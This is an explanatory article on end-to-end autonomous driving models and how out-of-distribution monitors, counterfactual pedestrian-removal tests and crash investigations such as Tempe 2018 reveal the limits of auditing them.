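# Out-of-distribution detection for end-to-end driving models

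## End-to-end driving models and the idea of out-of-distribution data

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes in data from a car's sensors and outputs either commands for the steering, throttle and brake or a short path for the car to follow. Engineers train the network as a whole, usually on recordings of good driving. Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the idea back three decades to ALVINN, a small network that steered a van along a 400-metre straight path at about 2 km/h.

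Such a network produces an output for any input, even when the input resembles nothing in its training data. Researchers call such input out-of-distribution (OOD). A monitor is a separate program that checks the driving model while it runs and can raise an alarm, for instance when it detects OOD input.

### One frame through two systems

When a man carries a mattress across the road twenty metres ahead of the car, a conventional driving system handles him with a perception pipeline, a chain of separate programs. The camera supplies an image, and the lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses, supplies a three-dimensional cloud of points. A detector draws a box around the man and labels it. A tracker links that box to the boxes in earlier frames to work out his speed. A predictor estimates where he will be in a few seconds, a planner picks a path that avoids him, and a controller turns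 the path into steering and braking.

Real pipelines have many more parts. Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, ran about thirty modules, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020). Dividing the system into modules lets engineers trace a mishap to the module at fault, but information is lost each time one module passes its output to the next. If a man carrying a mattress is reduced to a box labeled "pedestrian", later modules cannot recover the fact that the mattress blocks his view.

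*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022), a widely copied end-to-end model, processes the same frame differently. It crops the images from three cameras and joins them into one strip 704 pixels wide and 160 high. It sorts the lidar points into a flat grid seen from above, 32 metres on a side with cells of 12.5 centimetres, and keeps separate counts for points at ground level and above it. Another layer of the grid marks the next goal on the route.

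Two encoders, one for the image strip and one for the lidar grid, then turn these inputs into smaller, more abstract grids of numbers. At four depths, the encoders exchange information through a mechanism called attention. The model treats the two grids as 174 patches, 110 from the image and 64 from the lidar. For each patch, it computes how relevant every other patch is, then adds in their contents, weighted by relevance. The model can thus combine an image patch that shows the mattress with information from the lidar patch that holds its distance, and from a patch that shows a traffic light across the junction.

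The model reduces each encoder's output to 512 numbers and adds the two lists element by element. The resulting 512 numbers are the internal representation, the only information about the scene that the remaining layers receive. Those layers output four waypoints, positions the car should reach in turn, and an ordinary controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake. No step has to label the man or the mattress, which is one reason such models are hard to inspect.

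Combining sensors in this way is called fusion, and designers can do it at several points. Xiao and colleagues compared three of them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using a camera image and a depth image. Early fusion stacks depth as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. Mid fusion gives each sensor its own encoder and joins the results. Late fusion runs two complete driving networks and merges their outputs. Early fusion drove best in their tests. TransFuser, which fuses repeatedly in the middle of the network, cut collisions per kilometre by 48% compared with a method that exchanges information only between matching locations in the image and the lidar. The two studies used different networks and benchmarks, so they do not show which scheme is best. The choice still matters for a monitor, because early fusion leaves no separate camera or lidar representation to check.

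### Kinds of end-to-end model

The network that Xiao and colleagues tested is a direct-control model. It takes an image, the current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and outputs three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. TransFuser is a planner, which outputs a path. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find that paths have become the dominant output in research. They explain that monitoring software can check a path against obstacles and the edge of the road before the car follows it, whereas a steering angle gives it much less to check.

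Some planners also output intermediate predictions. *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, 2023) introduced UniAD, which performs detection, tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy prediction (which areas other road users will fill) before it plans a path. VAD works similarly but describes the scene with vectors instead of a dense grid, which takes less computation according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). These outputs look like those of a perception pipeline, but the plan doesn't always depend on them. According to the summary of UniAD on the CVPR conference site, the model can plan sensibly even when its own detection stage has missed a critical vehicle. This helps the model drive well, but it makes the detections a less reliable explanation of the plan.

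Vision-language-action models add a large network trained on both images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides them into single models that reason and produce the driving output themselves, and dual systems in which a slow language model guides a fast planner. Researchers have not yet shown that the language part improves driving. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) compares SimLingo, a language-based model, with TF++, a descendant of TransFuser about a tenth of SimLingo's size, and reports very similar driving performance.

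The distinction between planners and direct control is also not strict. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a network that first produces a path and a target speed, then feeds them to a second learned stage that commands throttle, brake and steering. A monitor could still inspect the path, but the second stage also receives scene information directly and can depart from that path.

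Public evidence about which kinds of end-to-end model are on the road in late 2026 is patchy. Openpilot Cinque, a driver-assistance model in production use, is a planner. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes its vision encoder of 353 million parameters, a part that outputs a plan, and another that estimates the position of the vehicle ahead. NVIDIA is preparing a vision-language-action model for cars. Matt Cragun of NVIDIA said at an industry event in September that the company shrinks the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super to about 2 billion parameters for use in vehicles (Nikkei Business Special, *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review*, 2026). A conventional stack runs beside it, and an arbitration layer chooses between the two.

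Direct control has been used on real roads, but the documented case is a research vehicle. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports on a small network, trained on 292,000 image-command pairs, that steers using only camera images. Many commercial systems cannot be classified. Guan and colleagues excluded proprietary systems from their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them.

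### Learning by imitation

Most of these models learn by imitating an expert driver, either a person or, in simulation, a program with perfect knowledge of the scene. Each recording pairs sensor input with the path the expert took, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average distance between its path and the expert's. Chitta and colleagues define the goal as finding the policy π that minimises the expected loss L(W, π(X)), where X is the sensor input and W is the expert's waypoints.

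Training minimises the average error, so it gives little weight to rare mistakes, even large ones. Suppose one frame in 100,000 shows a person carrying something large across the road, and the model's path is two metres wrong in every such frame. These mistakes add only 0.02 millimetres to the average error. Training will reduce the average far more by making the path slightly smoother along empty streets.

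Real datasets are lopsided in this way. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only planner trained on about 1,800 hours of public data, most of it uneventful. In uneventful driving, the current speed predicts the next speed very well, so a network can score highly by holding its speed, and then brake too late when the car ahead slows. More data of the same sort does not always help, and Tampuu and colleagues cite a case in which it made generalisation worse. One remedy they describe is to give more weight to frames with unusual steering angles. This works for sharp bends, but it would do little for the man with the mattress if the right response to him is gentle, ordinary braking.

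Imitation leaves a second gap in the training data, because an expert who always keeps to the middle of the lane never shows how to get back there. Once the model drifts, it sees views that the recordings lack, makes worse choices, and drifts further. Its own driving can therefore produce out-of-distribution inputs even when nothing unusual is happening on the street. Some developers respond with DAgger, a method in which the model drives and an expert labels the situations it gets into. *Lao Siji* applies DAgger to openpilot in reconstructed scenes.

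### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is OOD if it is unlike the data that a particular model was trained on. KE:SAI's planner was trained on 1,800 hours of driving, while NVIDIA's earlier Alpamayo 1 was trained on 80,000, according to KE:SAI. The man with the mattress may therefore be OOD for KE:SAI's planner but not for Alpamayo 1.

Inputs outside an automated car's operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its makers designed it, are often called OOD too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to separate the two meanings. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain but can still be OOD for the model, which may not have learned it from only a few training images. The paper also counts a sign as OOD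 for the model if the model failed to learn it because of how its developers tuned the training. This last case stretches the term, because if the training data contained plenty of examples, the input is familiar and the model is wrong about it. A monitor that compares inputs with training data would then have no basis for flagging the sign.

Hodge and colleagues also classify the ways data can change, where x is the input and y is the correct answer. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the correct answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same, as when a model trained by day drives at night. In a concept shift, the correct answer changes although the inputs look the same. A new law requiring drivers to stop for anyone waiting at the kerb would cause such a shift, and a monitor that checks only the inputs could not detect it.

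All this makes it easy to confuse an unfamiliar input with a wrong output or a dangerous situation. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated city streets and roundabouts in Parma, then tested it both there and in places it had never seen, including motorways with speeds up to 90 km/h. The model collided in 3.75% of the familiar episodes and 2.75% of the unfamiliar ones. The paper lists only 100 unfamiliar episodes, and 2.75% of 100 is not a whole number, so the exact gap deserves little weight. But unfamiliar places clearly did not cause a large increase in crashes, probably because motorways demand fewer hard decisions.

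The model in that experiment often made errors in familiar conditions. It left the drivable area in about 6% of the city episodes, partly because the expert it learned from cut corners. In most collisions, another vehicle cut in or hit the car from behind and the model could not avoid it, so the situation was dangerous even though the model's output was not wrong.

The model outputs acceleration and curvature, which is close to direct control, but its input is a clean, map-like image rather than camera images. A network that works from raw pixels must also handle glare, rain and odd textures, so unfamiliar input may well affect it more than it affected this model. With either kind of input, a monitor that detects novelty perfectly will still flag some harmless scenes and leave some lethal ones unflagged.

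### Scores, thresholds and what the numbers mean

A monitor usually produces a score, a single number that rises as the input looks less familiar or the plan looks worse. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The invented counts below describe a monitor that has scored 10,000 moments of driving, 100 of which required a response.

| Invented counts | Response needed | No response needed | Total |
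|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of moments needing an alarm that set one off, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless moments that set off an alarm, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, 80 out of 575, or about 14%. About six in seven alarms are false, even though recall is fairly high and the false-alarm rate seems low, because harmless moments vastly outnumber the others. If the monitor judged one moment per second, it would raise about 180 false alarms in an hour of harmless driving.

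Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more out-of-distribution inputs. It might cut false alarms to 99 and justified alarms to 60, which would raise precision to 38% but lower recall to 60%. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to specify a detector by its false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, not by an adjective like "robust".

Researchers often prefer to report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how rare bad cases are, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still have the poor precision shown in the table. Its meaning also depends on what the researchers counted as bad, so an AUROC of 0.95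 for telling fog from clear weather does not show how well the monitor predicts collisions.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded sensor data and researchers compare its output with what the human driver did. The output does not affect what the model receives next, because every frame comes from the recording. In open-loop testing, the Autoware Foundation's *AutoE2E* (2026), an open-source planner, produces a path that lies on average 0.745 metres from the recorded one over three seconds. Its developers state that the model has not yet demonstrated validated closed-loop driving.

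In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on a road, the model's output moves the car and so determines what the sensors pick up next. Only this kind of test exposes drift. It also catches networks that merely hold their speed, which can score very well on recordings. It is fairer to models that drive safely but differently from the human driver, because an open-loop test penalises a model for passing a man carrying a mattress on the left if the human passed him on the right, even if both were safe. Benchmarks such as NAVSIM fall between the two kinds. They score a planned path for safety and progress on real recordings, but the other road users do not react to it.

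Open-loop tests are least informative for direct-control models. The same steering command has different consequences at different speeds and in different cars, as Guan and colleagues point out, so its distance from the human's command is a poor guide to where the car would have ended up. Recordings are enough to test whether a monitor's score rises on strange scenes, but testing whether an alarm would have come early enough to avoid hitting a pedestrian requires a closed loop, usually in a simulator for safety. Simulated images differ from real ones, though, so a monitor fitted to real footage may flag every simulated frame as unfamiliar.

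## Why these models are harder to audit than perception pipelines

A test can reveal that a driving system makes mistakes, but an auditor also needs to find out which part caused a mistake and whether a repair worked. Both are easier to determine with a perception pipeline, as the investigation of a fatal 2018 crash shows.

### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the software's records to reconstruct how the system had classified her, and where it had expected her to go, at each moment before the impact.

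| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
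| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away, so the failure occurred later in the pipeline. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving sideways across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even that might not have been enough, because the software had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only from an unbroken series of observations under the pedestrian label.

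The records also showed a fault in the braking logic. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

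Since each fault belonged to a particular rule, Uber's engineers could repair them separately. They made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, added jaywalking as a possible goal, and removed the one-second delay. Then they ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also included other changes, so the replay does not show how much each repair contributed.

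A pipeline gives auditors records to read, but even good records make a system safer only if someone reads them. Before the crash, Uber's test cars had covered this route about 50,000 times and vehicle operators had described people crossing mid-block, yet the rule that erased an object's history was still in place.

### What a direct-control model leaves out

Suppose a direct-control model had been driving the Volvo. Its log would contain camera images, the car's speed, and the steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers could also save the network's internal representation, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. If the brake command stayed at zero, they could not tell from these records whether the network had failed to encode the woman or had encoded her position and movement correctly and still produced the wrong command. The first failure might call for better cameras or more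 images of people with bicycles, and the second for more examples of braking.

Auditors can test a pipeline's detector on recorded images. They label the pedestrians, run the detector, and count how many it missed at each distance and in each kind of light. They can't test a direct-control model's internal representation this way, because it is a list of numbers and nobody can say what each number should be.

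This also makes it difficult to write requirements for the parts. Car makers develop safety-related software under an international standard, ISO 26262, whose software section follows the V-model. Engineers break the requirements for the whole system down into requirements for each component, then test the components before they test the assembled system. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) applies the V-model to learned driving systems. A company could, for example, require a pedestrian detector to find a stated share of adults within 50 metres. For a direct-control model, it can only set requirements on the driving as a whole, and testing those takes a great deal of driving because serious failures are rare.

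Developers may also have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the model. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a direct-control model in the CARLA simulator and found that its driving performance varied considerably with the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Approval of one version is therefore weak evidence that the next would pass, even when the data and code are unchanged.

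Engineers can locate a fault in a pipeline by replacing the detector's output with the true positions of the surrounding people and vehicles. If the car still crashes, the fault lies in a later stage. They can't run this test on a direct-control model because it has no intermediate output to replace.

### Causal confusion

A network can produce a correct output for a bad reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to brake from recordings of human driving. Both receive the same view of the road and dashboard, except that the dashboard is masked for the second. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking from the light alone, without learning anything about pedestrians. It does very well on recordings but fails to brake for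 a pedestrian on the road, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what caused it. A telltale sign is that extra input improves the model's predictions on recordings but worsens its driving. De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in GTA V, in which one of two otherwise identical networks received the car's past positions. That network predicted recorded driving better, but it needed an average of 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the other network, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision figures have wide margins of error.

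Codevilla and colleagues found a version of this, which they call the inertia problem, in their direct-control model. In the recordings, a stopped car, for instance at a red light, is usually still stopped a moment later. The network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it has trouble setting off again once it has stopped. It needs the speed input to determine whether to speed up or slow down, so instead of removing that input, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual cues such as free space ahead and the state of the traffic lights.

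Giving the model more information about the car can make it more likely to encounter inputs that its training data barely cover, even on an ordinary street. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that every added variable, such as speed or the previous command, spreads the training data over more combinations.

Researchers disagree about whether more data would help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) argues that it would not, because a network that copies a sufficiently predictive input has solved the training problem exactly. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the network with the distracting input caught up on some tasks after many more demonstrations, but on others it never did.

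Planners can also depend too heavily on the car's own speed. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) altered the inputs of VAD on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and measured how far its planned path then was from the human driver's.

| Input to VAD | Average distance from the human's path | Object-detection score |
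|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m | 45.5 |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m | 0 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 45.5 |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing and still planned almost the same path. A small network with no camera input, given only a navigation command and the car's speed, acceleration and heading data, had a planning error of 0.35 metres, slightly lower than the intact VAD's.

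This is partly because the car is driving straight ahead in about 74% of the recordings. The cameras did have some effect, since blanking them raised the share of planned paths that hit an obstacle from 0.33% to 0.54%. But an auditor who knows only that a planner stays close to the human driver's path cannot conclude that it uses its cameras. A monitor that checks images for novelty also would not flag an ordinary image of a pedestrian, even if the planner was ignoring that pedestrian.

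### Auxiliary outputs and explanations

Some end-to-end models, such as UniAD and VAD, also output detections and forecasts, which an investigator could read much as the NTSB read Uber's log. But the model's plan is not guaranteed to be consistent with them. For example, UniAD can hit a vehicle that it has detected.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) shows that UniAD's planner can fail even when its perception output is good enough to complete the route. The experiments used UniAD's perception stages unchanged and replaced only its planner, with sixteen hand-written ones in turn. They ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds real drives and inserts extra cars. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best hand-written planner completed the route using the same perception output. In one scenario, a car was standing 20 metres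 ahead and UniAD drove into it after four seconds, though an auditor who checked only the detections would have found nothing wrong. The hand-written planner steered around the car.

The experiment also shows the value of a partly modular design, which let Look attribute those 31 crashes to the planner with some confidence. The other 151 remain unexplained, since perception, the replacement planner or an unavoidable situation could have caused them. The inserted obstacles were all cars, so the result may not hold for pedestrians. A readable planner also doesn't always drive better, as seven of the sixteen methods scored below UniAD's own planner.

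*CADET* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) uses a finer version of the same idea. Some planners store each detected object as a separate block of numbers. CADET blanks one block at a time and measures how far the plan moves. It then uses the object's position, speed and type to estimate whether that object could physically affect the car, and flags cases where the plan depends heavily on an object that could not. In SparseDrive, a planner of this kind, blanking a relevant object moved the plan 9.5 times as much on average as blanking an irrelevant one, but in some frames an irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a real hazard did.

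CADET relies on the planner's detections, so it cannot test the influence of a pedestrian the planner missed. It also defines relevance narrowly. A van parked at the kerb would score close to zero because it is off the car's path and not moving, yet a careful driver might slow down in case a child runs out from behind it. CADET could not audit a direct-control model at all, because such a model has no separate block for each object.

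Other methods try to explain a model's output without requiring separate parts. Atakishiyev and colleagues list several, including saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that most influenced the output, and written explanations that the model produces as it drives. A saliency map that highlights a pedestrian shows that those pixels influenced the output, but not whether they made the car slow down or speed up. A written explanation such as "slowing for a pedestrian" is another auxiliary output, and the braking might not depend on it. Explanations can still help engineers spot a pattern across many frames. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* reports that they give a better understanding of the inertia problem.

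Defenders of end-to-end models reply that a pipeline's readable outputs leave out information that later stages could use. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that an end-to-end network could learn to infer a car hidden in darkness from the reflection of its headlights, while a planner that receives only bounding boxes could not. Pipelines often drop the detector's uncertainty as well, so the planner treats a doubtful box like a certain one. Codevilla and colleagues also note that later stages cannot recover an object that the detector missed. These are good reasons to expect an end-to-end model to drive better in some situations, but they do not make its failures easier to diagnose.

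### Removing the pedestrian

An auditor who cannot interpret a model's internal numbers can still change its input and see what happens to its output. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues did this in September 2026 with six publicly released planners. Three of them (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2) belong to the TransFuser family, and the other three (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5) are vision-language-action models.

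Yang and colleagues took real frames that showed a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edited copies of each. In one, they removed the pedestrian and filled the gap with plausible background. In the other, they kept the pedestrian and made the scene look like night by darkening it, muting the colours, and adding noise and a blue tint. They checked the edits with a separate object detector, which found the pedestrian in every original image, 8.5% of the images after removal, and 89.9% of the night-style images.

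Each planner then produced three plans covering the next 2.5 seconds: O for the original frame, R for the frame with the pedestrian removed, and N for the night-style frame. The distance D between two plans is the average gap between the positions they give for the car at the same moment, sampled every tenth of a second. Yang and colleagues define two displacements and a ratio:

- F = D(O, R), the distance the plan moves when the pedestrian disappears
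- I = D(O, N), the distance the plan moves when only the lighting changes
- causal faithfulness ratio = average F ÷ average I

The paper argues that a planner should respond to the pedestrian and largely ignore the lighting, which would put the ratio of the pedestrian's effect to the lighting's effect well above 1. The ratios for all six planners were between 0.23 and 0.47, and the 95% confidence intervals were also below 1. On average, changing the light moved each planner's path more than removing the pedestrian did.

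The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because a milder lighting edit would have moved the plans less and raised the ratio. Some movement could also be appropriate, since a careful driver might slow down a little in the dark. Caution does not explain the results for three of the planners, though, which planned to drive faster in the night-style frames, DiffusionDrive by 37%, and passed closer to the pedestrian.

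Yang and colleagues also used 246 recorded scenes from Singapore to check whether the planners moved away from the pedestrian. The car was stationary in most scenes, so a plan to stay put was usually correct. To create situations that called for a reaction, they reran every scene with the speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. They kept the cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded path. This left 787 responses across the six planners.

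A response counted as genuine avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre on average and increased the clearance by at least half a metre. Where there was a night-style plan for comparison, F also had to exceed I, but no such plans were made at the artificial speeds. The first condition is undemanding, since braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice, shifts a plan by slightly more than half a metre on average over 2.5 seconds. Only 15 of the 787 responses (1.9%) qualified. The median change in clearance was 3 centimetres or less for every planner.

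When plans did shift, they often shifted the wrong way. At the recorded speeds, Yang and colleagues counted 121 shifted plans. Clearance rose in 43 of them and fell in 42. SimLingo's plan shifted towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times. SimLingo was trained in simulation, so the switch to real images may explain part of this.

The table compares collisions at 8 metres per second with and without the pedestrian in view, using a separate set of nuScenes frames from Boston and Singapore. "Planned distance" is the length of the planner's path divided by the length of the human driver's.

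| Planner | Planned distance | Causal faithfulness ratio | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

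Showing the planner the pedestrian changed its collision rate by less than four percentage points in every case. Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions depend on how far a planner intends to drive rather than what it perceives. DiffusionDrive, for example, seldom hits anyone because its plans are short. The table only partly supports this conclusion, since Alpamayo 1.5 plans slightly further than AutoVLA and collides about a third as often. Still, a planner that is safe because its plans are short could become dangerous if its developers trained it to make better progress.

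Benchmark rankings were poor predictors of how well the planners kept their distance from pedestrians in the Singapore scenes. Yang and colleagues ranked the six planners by how often they stayed at least 1.5 seconds away from pedestrians, then compared that order with the benchmark rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.09 for the NAVSIM leaderboard and 0.43 for the error on nuScenes. AutoVLA had the best NAVSIM score of the six across all 783 Singapore scenes, but came fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby. The steadiness of a planner's path when the researchers removed a pedestrian who required no reaction was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. With only six planners, even that correlation falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

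The test has other limits. It is open-loop, so a planner that would have reacted in a later frame had no chance to do so. The edits also left traces that affected the plans. When the researchers pasted similar filled-in patches onto empty road, the plans moved 5% to 17% as much as when a pedestrian was removed. For the vision-language-action models, the researchers edited only the front camera's images, though they used only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian.

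The artificial speeds are a bigger concern. AutoVLA receives four successive frames from each camera, and in many scenes those frames came from a standing car while the speed input was 8 metres per second. Such contradictory input is itself out-of-distribution, and the planners might respond better to a pedestrian when all their inputs agree. The recorded speeds avoid this problem, but they yielded only 53 cases that called for a reaction. A planner genuinely avoided the pedestrian in one of them, which is the same rate as with the artificial speeds but from a much smaller sample.

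All six models output a path, so the numbers do not carry over to models that output brake and steering commands directly. The same method could still be used to audit those models, because it needs no access to the network's internals. An auditor would compare the commands for the original and edited frames, then use a simulated car to convert the difference into metres. The main obstacle is likely to be a lack of data. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 frames are enough to establish that lighting affects a planner's output more than the pedestrian does, but that judging whether a planner responds properly to danger takes hundreds of frames in which the car really needs to react. A developer may not have that many recordings of a rare sight, such as a man carrying a mattress across the road.

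## Deciding which pedestrian situations count as unfamiliar

The phrase "unfamiliar pedestrian" is too vague to test. Two engineers who used it to sort the same recordings would produce different lists, and a monitor could do well on one list and badly on the other. A testable case needs a written description precise enough that both engineers would sort almost every recording the same way. It also needs evidence that the driving model's training data contained few or no examples of the case.

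### What is new about the pedestrian

The table sorts cases by what is new in them. This affects whether a monitor could notice the novelty in a single camera frame.

| What is new | Examples | Is one frame enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Costume, wheelchair, large load | Yes, once the person is close enough |
| Posture | Lying, crouching | Usually, though it takes several frames to see that someone is not getting up |
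| Behaviour | Stepping out, walking along the lane | Rarely, because speed and direction show only across frames |
| Context | A crowd on a motorway | Yes, if the frame also shows what kind of road it is |
| Rare combination | A child at dusk in rain | Yes, but only for a monitor that considers the features together |

Pedestrian behaviour is hard to classify as familiar or unfamiliar because a single frame may not show it. A woman standing at the kerb can look the same whether she is waiting or about to run. Some driving models receive only one frame at a time, so a child running across the lane gives them almost the same input as a child standing there. The running may be dangerous, but it can hardly be out-of-distribution for a model that cannot detect it. A monitor could still detect it by storing earlier frames itself.

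Monitors that examine one thing at a time can miss unusual contexts and combinations. Each person in a crowd on a motorway may look ordinary when cropped out of the image. Or suppose 2% of a model's training frames show a child, 5% were recorded at dusk and 10% in rain. If these features were independent, all three would occur together in one frame in 10,000. The true share is probably lower, since fewer children are out on wet evenings. A monitor that checked the three features separately would find nothing unusual in such a frame.

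Many cases belong in more than one row. A man carrying a mattress looks unusual, and if he walks along the lane, his behaviour is unusual too. Testers should record each kind of novelty separately so that they can tell which one a monitor missed.

### Two collisions under investigation

On November 28, 2023, a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires supervision, struck and killed Johna Story, 71, on an Arizona highway, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*. She had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around an earlier accident, where sun glare had impaired drivers' vision. Her behaviour and the context were both unusual, and glare degraded the car's camera images.

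FSD relies only on cameras, and it includes a monitor of sorts, a degradation detection system that should warn the driver when the cameras cannot see well. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined this crash and eight others in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

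NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and in July it sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by August 12. The case still appeared to be open in December. NHTSA has not named the software version in the Arizona car, so it is unclear whether an end-to-end model was driving.

The second collision happened in clear daylight. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica when a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five queued cars and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo. It braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

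Only the child's behaviour was unusual, and the queue may have hidden her until shortly before the impact. At 17 mph a car travels 7.6 metres a second, so an alarm triggered by the sight of her running might have come too late. The surroundings gave earlier reasons for caution. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and the agency is investigating whether the car drove carefully enough for the time and place. But a street outside a school may be familiar to a model trained on city driving, so a novelty monitor might not flag it.

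The NTSB was still investigating in September 2026. Neither agency has said whether Waymo's fifth-generation system is end-to-end, so it is unclear whether either collision counts as a failure of an end-to-end model.

### Image conditions and meaning

Glare and darkness are forms of covariate shift that change how the whole image looks. A person lying in the lane alters only a small part of the image, but the car should respond very differently. Researchers call this a semantic shift, a change in what the scene means.

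NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), written for its Tesla investigation, defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne dust or a light source, that inhibit the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote explains that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness. This definition suits an investigation because it ties the condition to the car's abilities. It is harder to use for building a test set, because testers must know how well the system classified objects on a misty morning before they can decide whether that morning qualifies. A test specification should use quantities that testers can measure in advance, such as the visibility range in metres.

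Changes in image conditions can easily have a larger effect than a small pedestrian. If TransFuser's 704-pixel-wide strip of camera images spans about 130 degrees, an adult standing 50 metres away is roughly 10 pixels tall and 3 wide, or 0.03% of the strip. The person may fall entirely within one of the strip's 110 patches.

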